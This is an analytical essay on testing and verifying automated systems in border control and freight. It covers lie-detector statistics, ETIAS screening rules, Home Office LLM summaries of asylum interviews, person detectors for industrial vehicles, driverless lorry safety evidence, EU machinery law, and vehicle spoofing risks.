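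Those averages rest on 18 results. The software scored above 50% for 13 of them, and if each counts as one independent trial, the true share above 50% could be from about 49% to 88%. The volunteers' sex may also have helped the network. Sex was one of the 38 inputs, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), and seven of the ten women were in the deceptive group, compared with ten of the 22 men. Classifying every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful would have been right for 19 of the 32 people, or 59%. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data and that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have affected the results. They expected a larger group of volunteers to improve accuracy on people the network had not been trained on.

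### From a face to a lie

Testing more volunteers would not answer the main scientific objection. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a chain of assumptions in which facial movements reveal a mental state, the mental state reveals a lie, and the lie reveals that the traveller is a risk. Each assumption is weak. Honest people, like liars, try to appear honest when an interview matters to them, and a review of 158 possible cues to deception found most of them unreliable. A volunteer who hides soap powder on a researcher's instructions may also behave differently from a smuggler who faces prison.

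Their objection to the frame rate is less convincing. They note that researchers usually film micro-expressions, which last a fraction of a second, at 200 frames per second, while iBorderCtrl used 30. But O'Shea and colleagues say their system uses "microgestures", such as an eyelid closing, and needs no theory of what these mean because the network learns which combinations accompany lies. The system therefore doesn't rely on a disputed theory of expressions, but the developers' only evidence that such combinations exist comes from the 32 volunteers. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2024 paper by the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, who say that decades of research have found no unique cue or combination of cues to deception.

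Even if the reported accuracy were real, most alarms would be false. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate what would happen if 5% of travellers lied. Of 1,000 people, 50 would be lying, and the system would flag about 37 of them and 232 of the 950 who told the truth. Fewer than 14% of those flagged would be liars. An alarm would be more likely to be right than wrong only if at least a quarter of all travellers lied.

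The Intercept (2019) tried the system on a journalist and got a false positive, which proves little about the error rate. The pilots could have provided better evidence. The project's official summary calls their results "very interesting and promising", but the detailed results remain unpublished.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency in 2019 for the project's documents, including its ethics reports. To protect the companies' commercial interests, the agency had refused him full access. He obtained about 45 documents, many heavily blacked out, including sections on the ethical implications of false positives. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* summarises the ruling of 7 September 2023 in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected his appeal for more. An error rate from a publicly funded trial reveals little about how to copy the product, though a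 company may have a fair claim to keep its source code secret.

### Screening rules for visa-free visitors

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who need no visa to apply online for permission to travel to 30 European countries. It will compare each application with EU databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the applicant should get an authorisation within minutes. If something does, officials in the responsible country must review the application by hand and decide.

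The law that created the system, in its chapter *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, calls the rules an algorithm that enables profiling. They compare an application with "risk indicators", which are combinations of:

- age range, sex and nationality;
- country and city of residence;
- level of education;
- type of job.

A hypothetical indicator might flag men aged 20 to 30 from a certain city who have only primary education. No indicator may rest solely on age or sex, and none may use information that reveals traits such as race, religion or disability. Permitted inputs can still act as proxies for forbidden ones. *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that the system's advisory board on fundamental rights warned about nationality and place of residence for this reason. The board gave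 the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are Black.

The European Commission defines the risks partly from statistics on overstays and refused entries in the EES, so errors in that database could distort those definitions. Suppose five in every 1,000 visitors from each of two countries overstay. Border posts fail to record one exit in 1,000 for the first country and ten in 1,000 for the second, whose citizens mostly use an overloaded airport. The statistics would show about six overstayers per 1,000 from the first country and 15 from the second, and an indicator based on them would flag people from the second country because the airport had failed to record exits.

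Several bodies check the rules, though none of them is fully separate from the system:

- The ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, writes the indicators and also has to assess them before and after use.
- A Screening Board must be consulted before the unit adds, changes or deletes an indicator.
- The Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months.
- The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board gives advice. Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* lists its five members, who come from Frontex's rights office, its consultative forum, the EU's two data protection bodies and its rights agency.

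The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) recommended that the Commission compare the number of people the rules flag with the number officials finally refuse, and check for discrimination. The comparison would expose an indicator that produced thousands of hits and hardly any refusals. But it measures whether officials agree with the rules, not whether the rules are right, and it leaves out everyone the rules did not flag.

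ETIAS has no start date yet. It was first due in November 2023, and in August the EU postponed it again, this time from the last quarter of 2026, as Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported. In October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told member states that it would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. Poland is planning for April to June, Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports. A Croatian border official quoted in Mondo's *ETIAS mijenja putovanja u EU* thinks autumn or the end of the year is more realistic, because of problems collecting the €20 fee.

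The ETIAS screening rules don't need machine learning, since people choose the indicators and the software looks for matches. The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer wrote in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, December 2024) that the profiling did not yet involve AI, but that a report by eu-LISA, the agency building ETIAS, suggested using AI to detect "suspicious requests". Statewatch says it is still uncertain how ETIAS will use AI. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that authorities may not use self-learning systems to set the criteria for screening air passengers, partly because a person could not find out why the system had picked them. That case concerned a different law, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to ETIAS.

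### Sorting cases in the UK

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a visa "streaming" tool that graded applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Red applications got more scrutiny. Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated and that it reinforced itself, because past refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, without accepting their claims, so no court ruled on it. The public never learned how often the red grades were justified.

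Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which people immigration officers should deal with first, including for removal from the country. The government describes it as rules-based. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that officers had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. These explanations would help a reviewer find out why officers disagree with the tool, but requiring them only for rejections makes accepting a recommendation the quicker choice for an officer with a long list of cases.

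### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024 the Home Office tested two tools based on large language models. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results.

| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
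|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked all the interview summaries and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials saw any. Reviewers later examined a sample of the decisions and approved a similar share in both groups. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

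That conclusion applies only to summaries that had already passed a specialist's check. Without the specialists, about 900 of every 10,000 summaries would reach officials with something wrong or missing. The 23-minute saving does not account for the time specialists would spend checking. That saving was 32% of the usual review time, so officials without the tool needed about 72 minutes per transcript. A specialist who read the transcript that carefully to check a summary would take about three times as long as the tool saves.

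The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of quality. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases and approved about 90% of the decisions in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points. Officials recorded their own times, and the units took part because they were available.

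Users' opinions are also weak evidence. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were six people. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, but including them would make errors much easier to catch.

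The summary tool "has not yet been rolled out operationally", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. *Automating the hostile environment*, a page by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, reports that the search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers and that the pilots used GPT-4. That model is now several generations old. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would need a new test to know how many and of what kind. In March 2026 the minister Alex Norris was still citing the 2024 pilot results in Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026).

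Applicants could catch some errors, since they know what they said. But they are not told when officials use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a university event page. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, an independent inspection and remedies for people affected.

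### Errors in translation

A summary can match the transcript and still be wrong, because many applicants speak through an interpreter or in a second language. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of added inaccuracy when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. A vague phrase from an interpreter can become a definite statement in the summary, and an official who reads only the summary cannot tell that the original wording was vague.

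Machine translation has already damaged asylum claims in the United States. In a case the news site Rest of World reported in 2023, a court rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's claim because her written statement appeared to contradict her interviews. She had told interviewers she went through an event alone, but the statement mentioned other people. A translator later found that the translation software had changed "I" to "we".

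Most measures of translation quality would treat a mistake as small if nearly every word was right, even if the mistake changed a fact that decides an asylum claim. An asylum service therefore needs to count errors in those facts, such as who was present, when something happened and whether a sentence was negative. Testers could have a second interpreter translate the audio recording without seeing the first translation, and then compare the two. They would need to do this for each language and dialect, because good results in Spanish are weak evidence of good results in Pashto.

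### Does a score only direct attention?

A measurement is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Validity is separate from robustness. Engineers could make a lie detector give the same score in any light, on any camera and after any attempt to tamper with it, but it might still be measuring nervousness instead of lying. Nervous travellers, including refugees who are afraid of uniforms, would then consistently get high scores. More software testing cannot fix this unless it includes people known to be lying for reasons like those of real travellers.

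Defenders reply that the score only helps officers choose whom to question, and that the officers then find out the truth. They argue that since officers can't question everyone at length, an imperfect guide is better than none. The iBorderCtrl figures support this argument if they are accurate. An officer who questioned the 269 people flagged out of 1,000 would question 37 of the 50 liars, compared with about 13 if the 269 were chosen at random. But if the score is invalid, it does no better than random choice, and it may select the same kinds of people every time.

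The reply also depends on officers judging the flagged person independently. The face-matching experiments in Maryland suggest otherwise, especially when people cannot see the evidence clearly. An officer given a deception score is in that position, because nobody can check 38 channels of facial movement by eye. People sometimes overruled the software in the study by Hua and colleagues, but there they could compare the faces themselves.

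In the Home Office pilot, no interviewee felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because a summary can influence people without their noticing. A better test would be to give officials the same case with different summaries and compare their decisions.

Officers may also never learn that a score was wrong. MIT Technology Review describes an American robbery trial in which a police lieutenant called the polygraph a reliable "truth indicator" and said he had never seen anyone who showed signs of deception turn out to be truthful. The jury convicted the defendant, who had failed the test days after his mother's death, but a second jury later acquitted him.

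Extra scrutiny of flagged travellers can make a useless score look accurate. Suppose a score flags 1,000 travellers at random and leaves another 1,000 unflagged, and 50 people in each group have a fault in their papers that justifies refusal. Officers give the flagged travellers a long interview, which finds 80% of such faults, and the others a quick check, which finds only 20%. They therefore refuse 40 flagged travellers and 10 unflagged ones. Flagged travellers would appear four times as risky in the refusal statistics, and new rules based on those statistics would create a feedback loop.

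### What an agency could verify

Agencies can still test parts of these systems. Experts can judge the same cases without seeing the software's output, and the agency can measure how often the two agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is common, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

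If an expert and a model each find 90% of applicants credible, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect. The agency should also measure how well two experts agree with each other, because it cannot expect a model to match a standard that experts do not share. Summaries are easier to check than credibility. Experts can list the important facts in a transcript before they read the summary, then count the facts that the summary omits, changes or invents.

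Testers can also change something that should not matter and see whether the output changes. For a lie detector, this could be the lighting or the camera. For a language model, it could be the applicant's name or the order of two unrelated answers. Testers could also run the same input more than once, since some models give different answers each time. For ETIAS, Frontex could change only the city in a set of test applications and count how many gain or lose a hit. A system that fails such a test is unreliable, but passing is not enough, because software that called everyone truthful would also pass.

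Appeals provide an outside judgement of refusals, but they do not reveal wrong approvals. People with lawyers also probably appeal more often and more successfully. An asylum service could still assign cases at random to officials with and without summaries and compare the share of refusals that judges overturn. It would need about 1,500 decided appeals in each group, far more than the Home Office's pilot could have produced, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 40% to 45%.

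The hardest errors to find are among the people the system passed. TRESSPASS's *White paper on standardisation for risk based border crossing points* (2022), from another EU-funded project, proposes that the Commission set a maximum "residual risk" (the risk that remains after all checks) for each threat and require a common method for measuring it. Measuring it requires random checks of cases the software passed, as in customs. ETIAS officials could review a sample of automatic approvals mixed with flagged applications, without knowing which were which.

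ETIAS could base its overstay indicators on better evidence than expert opinion, because the EES should eventually show who left on time. Frontex could run each new indicator for six months without acting on the results, recording whom it would have flagged. If those visitors overstayed no more often than others, Frontex could delete the indicator before it delayed anyone. The test would work only if border posts recorded exits reliably.

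A similar trial could test part of a lie detector. Travellers using iBorderCtrl answered questions about what was in their luggage, and officers can check those answers by opening it. Officers would have to search everyone in the trial, whatever their score. If one traveller in 100 lied about a bag, it would take about 10,000 searches to find 100 liars. A good result would apply only to lies about luggage, and would not show that the software could tell whether someone planned to go home.

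## Driverless vehicles and machines that move freight

When a driverless tractor in a container yard fails to detect a worker, nobody has time to step in, whereas customs can correct a wrong tariff code and an officer can recheck a traveller's face. Engineers have dealt with dangerous machines for much longer than with machine learning, and their settled method for deciding how often a safety device may fail is poorly suited to software that learns to recognise people.

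### A tolerable rate of failure

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers controls that must work to prevent injury, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. Under ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for machine controls, engineers ask how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether a person could get out of the way. The answers determine which of five performance levels the control must meet. Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, which are those that leave the safety function unable to act.

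| Level | Typical case | Fewer than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10,000 hours |
| b | Slight injury, with frequent exposure or little chance of escape | 100,000 hours |
| c | Slight injury with both, or serious injury with neither | about 330,000 hours |
| d | Serious injury, with one of the two | 1 million hours |
| e | Serious injury, with both | 10 million hours |

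For ordinary components, engineers can calculate whether a design meets the limit, because manufacturers know roughly how often a relay sticks, for example. If one relay fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, two relays that check each other every hour will both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, provided they fail independently. If 2% of failures come from a shared cause, such as overheating in the same cabinet, the two relays will fail together once in 500,000 hours, and the shared cause will account for nearly all the risk of a double failure.

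A learned person detector can miss someone even when nothing has broken. Its training data may have included too few crouching people, in which case it will miss the next crouching person too. Nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like to a camera, so there is no complete specification to test the detector against, and the training data has to serve as the specification instead.

### Nine frames in a factory hall

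Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, tried to apply the method anyway. Their paper, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describes a robot arm that shares a hall with workers and automated guided vehicles. Three ceiling cameras monitor the area. The arm keeps working if the software detects a vehicle but must stop if it detects a person.

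The team set the limit at level b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They then tested the detector on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people, many of them partly hidden or fully covered by protective clothing. It missed 1,897, about 25%. That is far above the limit, but the arm need not rely on a single frame. If the software misses a person only when it fails in *n* frames in a row, and the failures are independent, then

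0.2518^*n* < 10⁻⁵

which holds from *n* = 9 upwards.

Kurzidem and colleagues state that this works only if the frames are statistically independent, but the frames in their own examples are not. In one example, a person bends down to tie a shoe, and in another, a person carries a box that hides most of the body. Neither person looks much different a tenth of a second later, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them nine times.

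The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour, a mismatch the paper does not mention. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. With a worker always in view, the software would miss a whole group about once every 60 hours, even if misses in different frames were independent. Using 15 frames would bring the rate below the limit but would take 1.5 seconds, in which a worker walking at the paper's assumed top speed of 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres.

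Level b is also a modest target for a forklift or a yard tractor, which can kill, because it suits machines that can cause only slight injuries. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires level d for detecting people.

The proposed remedies are sensible. Using several cameras leaves fewer workers hidden from view, and a conventional motion detector, without machine learning, picks up people in unusual poses. But a motion detector is of little use for someone lying still on the floor, who is also least able to get away.

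### What a certified sensor can take over

The Fraunhofer team assumed that the guided vehicles in the hall had their own non-AI safety functions to stop for people. This is usual in warehouses. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the path ahead, measures the distance to whatever it hits and cuts the drive if something is too close. It doesn't need to distinguish people from pallets, so its maker can test and certify it in the conventional way.

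How much the scanner can guarantee depends on speed. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, stops in

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A hypothetical yard tractor reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops in 2 metres when travelling at 2 metres per second, in 6 metres at 4, and in 20 metres at 8. If the scanner's certified range is 6 metres, then at speeds up to 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h, the scanner alone can stop the tractor before it hits anyone standing in its path. A camera model can still help by slowing the tractor earlier. If the model misses a worker, the scanner triggers hard braking, which may shift the load but leaves the worker unhurt.

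The port may want to run the tractor at 8 metres per second whenever the camera model classifies the road as clear, which makes the model the safety function. If the model misses a worker, the bumper scanner reacts only at 6 metres, and the tractor hits them at about 7.5 metres per second. Although the scanner is unchanged, almost all the evidence that the tractor is safe must now be about the model. A buyer should therefore ask whether the model can only slow the vehicle or can also let it go faster.

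Many scanners cover only one horizontal plane, so they may miss an arm or a raised load, and none can detect anything through a container. Heavy rain can also cause false stops.

### Six stages for a worker behind a container

Suppose workers on foot sometimes emerge from gaps between rows of containers. Without other information, every tractor has to pass every gap at 2 metres per second. If the port puts cameras on masts and runs a detection model on the footage, tractors can pass at 4 metres per second and slow down only when the model detects someone near a gap.

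The port could justify this with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a road sign detector. Each stage supplies part of the argument, with the assumptions written beside the claims. The yard example below is invented.

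Stage one sets the scope. Paterson and colleagues stress that a claim about safety, unlike one about accuracy, is meaningful only for a particular system in a particular place. Here the system requirement is that no tractor may pass a gap faster than 2 metres per second when a worker is near it. The scope also covers the yard's lighting and weather, the training that everyone on foot has had, and the fallback of crawling past every gap if a camera fails.

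Stage two turns this into a requirement on the model. If the detector may take one second, and the tractor half a second more, the tractor travels 6 metres before it starts to brake and another 3 while slowing down, so the process must begin 9 metres from the gap. It takes 2.5 seconds in all. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, so the cameras have to watch at least that far back from the gap. With a margin, the requirement might read:

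*When a worker is within 5 metres of the gap and one camera can see at least a third of the worker's body, the detector reports a person within one second, in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.*

One miss in 1,000 may be too many. If 50 tractors each work 6,000 hours a year and pass a worker near a gap once every ten hours, they would have 30,000 such encounters a year, and the detector would miss the worker in 30 of them. If one worker in 200 steps out at just that moment, then about once every seven years a worker would walk in front of a tractor that hadn't slowed. The port may well decide to require a lower miss rate. It must also deal separately with workers whom no camera can see, because the requirement doesn't cover them.

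Stage three concerns the data. The port needs one set of images for training, another for choosing between models, and a third that the developers never see. Each set should include the three kinds of case that the Fraunhofer detector failed on, namely people who are obscured, in odd poses or in unexpected clothing, both at night and in rain. Somebody also has to check the labels, because the model learns to miss workers if labellers missed them in the training images.

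In stage four, the developers train the model and justify their choices. The most important choice is probably the alarm threshold, because a port that loses too much time to false alarms will be tempted to raise it later.

Stage five, verification, uses the unseen data. The port needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, by the Rule of 3. To make the same claim for night or rain alone, it needs about 3,000 more in that condition. Repeat walks by the same few volunteers, or frames from one video, would not count as independent.

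In stage six, the team deploys the model in the real yard, where even a perfect detection is useless if the radio message reaches the tractor two seconds late. The team also checks whether its assumptions still hold. If the port gives its inspectors electric scooters that travel at 5 metres per second, they will cover 12.5 metres while the tractor slows down. The 5-metre zone will then be far too short, and the team will have to go back to stage two. Such returns are an expected part of AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues intend the stages to run alongside development. They designed the method mainly for conventional models that learn before deployment, not for large language models.

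### The case against safety cases

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned of this confirmation bias for years. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paper exercise and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

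Machine learning makes it more tempting to choose favourable evidence, because developers can nearly always find some test set on which the model does well. The ready-made argument patterns that AMLAS supplies for every stage add to the danger. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument where it doesn't belong can be dangerous, but reply that explicit patterns at least show engineers what they must fill in for each new system.

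Defenders of assurance cases say that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a checklist would have been no better at finding an unexpected hazard. A written argument gives critics something definite to attack, but this helps only if somebody does attack it. A port could pay independent reviewers to look for a worker, a pose or a corner of the yard that defeats the argument, and refuse to start until the developers have answered every objection. A reviewer could defeat the nine-frame calculation, for example, by pointing out that a person tying a shoe may not move between frames.

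### Driverless lorries in Texas

On public roads the machines are heavier and faster, and operators can't train pedestrians to be safe around them. The American company Aurora began hauling freight commercially without drivers in Texas in April 2025. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that the company's lorries now also run between Fort Worth and Phoenix in about 15 hours. A human driver would take roughly twice as long because of compulsory rest. In early 2026 Aurora had 30 lorries, ten of them fully driverless. Many of the lorries carried a human observer because manufacturers such as Paccar insisted on one.

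In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised a new lorry model that runs without the observer, and the first arrived in the summer. In late October, the company expected to have 200 driverless lorries operating by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. One customer plans to use them between Dallas and Laredo, the crossing that Aurora says handles about 40% of freight between the United States and Mexico. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas.

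Aurora said early in the year that it had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles with zero "Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles by June. Aurora's safety claim excludes any collision that the company blames on someone else, while statistics for human drivers usually count every crash, whoever caused it. A fair comparison would need a list of all collisions, with enough detail for an outsider to judge the cause. Aurora has published the framework of its safety case and a summary report on its driverless operations, but not the full argument with its evidence, so outsiders cannot give the safety case the adversarial scrutiny that would make it convincing.

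No US federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road. The most prominent federal decisions on driverless lorries concern what happens when one stops. Drivers who stop on a highway must normally put out warning triangles, which is impossible with no one on board. In FMCSA (2024), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused to let Aurora and Waymo use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reported the agency's reason, which was that the "limited data presented" did not show that beacons would likely be as safe across the industry.

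FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) then gave that company alone a waiver from 10 April to 9 July. FMCSA (2026) asked for comments on a wider exemption, open to any carrier that notifies the agency in writing and runs lorries able to drive themselves without human help under set conditions. By late October the agency had granted an exemption, over the objections of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and road safety groups. The Truck Safety Coalition complained of a "scarcity of information". Aurora presents the decision as clearing the way for driverless freight at scale. Legally it does, but the evidence behind it concerned whether other drivers notice a stationary lorry and did not cover how well the software drives.

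### How many miles would be enough

In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its operator would need

3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a death. Crashes involving large lorries kill more people per lorry mile, about 1.7 per 100 million, which lowers the requirement to some 176 million miles. One death along the way raises it to about 280 million.

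Aurora's 440,000 miles are 0.25 per cent of that. Lorries with human drivers would have caused, on average, less than one hundredth of a death over the same distance, so a record with no deaths was almost certain whether or not Aurora's lorries were safer. Statistically, that record rules out only death rates more than about 400 times the human rate.

If driverless lorries killed half as many people per mile as human-driven ones, they would still have only a 22% chance of completing 176 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change and the roads are similar. Aurora had issued four major releases by early 2026, and each could in principle restart the mileage count. Its lorries run mostly on long-distance highways, which are safer per mile than other roads, so a fair benchmark would be even stricter.

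At 150,000 miles per lorry per year, a fleet of 200 would need about six years to prove its safety on the road. The 30,000 lorries that Aurora has said it expects by 2030 would need two weeks, but they would already be in wide use by then. A fleet that size would kill about 75 people a year if it drove exactly as well as humans do.

Operators therefore have to argue from other evidence as well. Less serious crashes are more common, so they are easier to count. If human-driven lorries had, say, one reportable crash per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough. But a driverless lorry that has few minor crashes may still fail to detect a car stopped across a dark highway. Simulations and staged tests can cover such cases directly, but only those that the testers thought to include.

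### Machines under EU law

In the EU, lorries on public roads need approval under vehicle law, while yard tractors, forklifts and warehouse robots generally count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies to machinery from 20 January 2027. The regulation sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before sale, and explicitly covers software and autonomous systems.

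AI that performs a safety function in a machine was also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the European Union's 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component". Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a supplier could market a model that lets a yard tractor go faster on a clear road as "performance optimisation", but the model would still be a safety component because an error could kill someone.

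The amendment also moved the rules for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to machines, and none of them sets a standard for accuracy or robustness. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The delegated acts are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

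EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational-risk body, describes the legislators' aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them. On this view, the change leaves no gap and spares manufacturers from assessing the same person detector twice. The general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until standards for AI in machinery exist. The AI Act's rules for AI in products now also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery gets no extra delay.

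The rules may leave a gap. For more than 18 months after January 2027, companies can sell new machines with learned person detectors before any AI-specific requirement applies to them. The amendment has no provision that restores the AI Act's requirements if the Commission adopts its acts late. The acts must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected", which leaves room for weaker wording, and EUROGIP itself says the real effect will depend on the acts' content. The high-risk category covers a safety component only if the product needs assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires this for machine learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer could argue that a model frozen after training does not evolve and therefore falls outside the category.

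A manufacturer whose tractor runs over workers will break the law in 2027 whatever the delegated acts contain. But it will be hard to prove whether a learned detector is good enough, because inspectors and manufacturers will have no agreed test or error rate to judge it by. An inspector who doubts a detector will be able to cite only a general duty.

### Remote takeovers and false positions

Failure rates per hour describe faults that occur in one machine at a time. They do not account for an attacker who could use a malicious update to disable the safety functions of every vehicle in a fleet at once.

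The NIS Cooperation Group, which also assessed border scanners, identified 107 risks in connected and automated vehicles and ranked 14 of them as top risks. A summary of the assessment, Connected Automated Driving's *NIS Cooperation Group* (2026), lists the systems that control the vehicle and make its decisions among the most critical, because an attack on them could kill people. Communication links and cloud servers are the typical entry points for attacks. The group found that the EU's vehicle approval rules address several of the risks but not all, because legislators wrote them mainly for traffic safety. A supplier under pressure from a foreign government could hide a function in an update sent through an authorised channel, bypassing many of the controls required for approval. The group recommends measures to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for components that can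 be updated remotely, and national powers to exclude such suppliers from critical supply chains.

A separate safety sensor helps here too, if it acts directly on the brakes and nobody can reprogram it remotely. The speed limit needs the same protection, because the sensor can't stop a tractor in time if an attacker has accelerated it to 8 metres per second. A port can test both protections by giving penetration testers full control of the driving computer and asking them to try to hit a dummy with the tractor.

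A person can interfere with a vehicle's satellite positioning without access to the vehicle. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming), and a more elaborate one can imitate them and produce a false position (spoofing). In 2012 a driver hiding his company pickup's location from his employer used a jammer near Newark airport and disrupted a landing system being tested there. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and analysts at the maritime data company Windward attributed the accident to jamming.

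A jammed vehicle can usually detect that it has lost its position and stop, which causes a delay. Spoofing is more dangerous because everything may seem normal. The hypothetical yard tractor uses its satellite position to slow down near occupied gaps. If a false signal shifts that position by 10 metres, the tractor may slow down in the wrong place and pass the worker at full speed, even though its person detector is working perfectly. Comparing the satellite position with the wheel sensors exposes a sudden jump, but a shift of 10 centimetres a second, which adds up to a metre in ten seconds, is harder to tell from ordinary drift. If the tractor instead read a fixed marker as it approached each gap, it would not need satellites for this function.

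Broadcasting false signals is generally illegal, even for a test, but engineers can feed them into the receiver by cable. They would start with a jump of 10 metres, then try slower and slower shifts until the tractor no longer detects them, and measure how far it has moved from where it should be by then.
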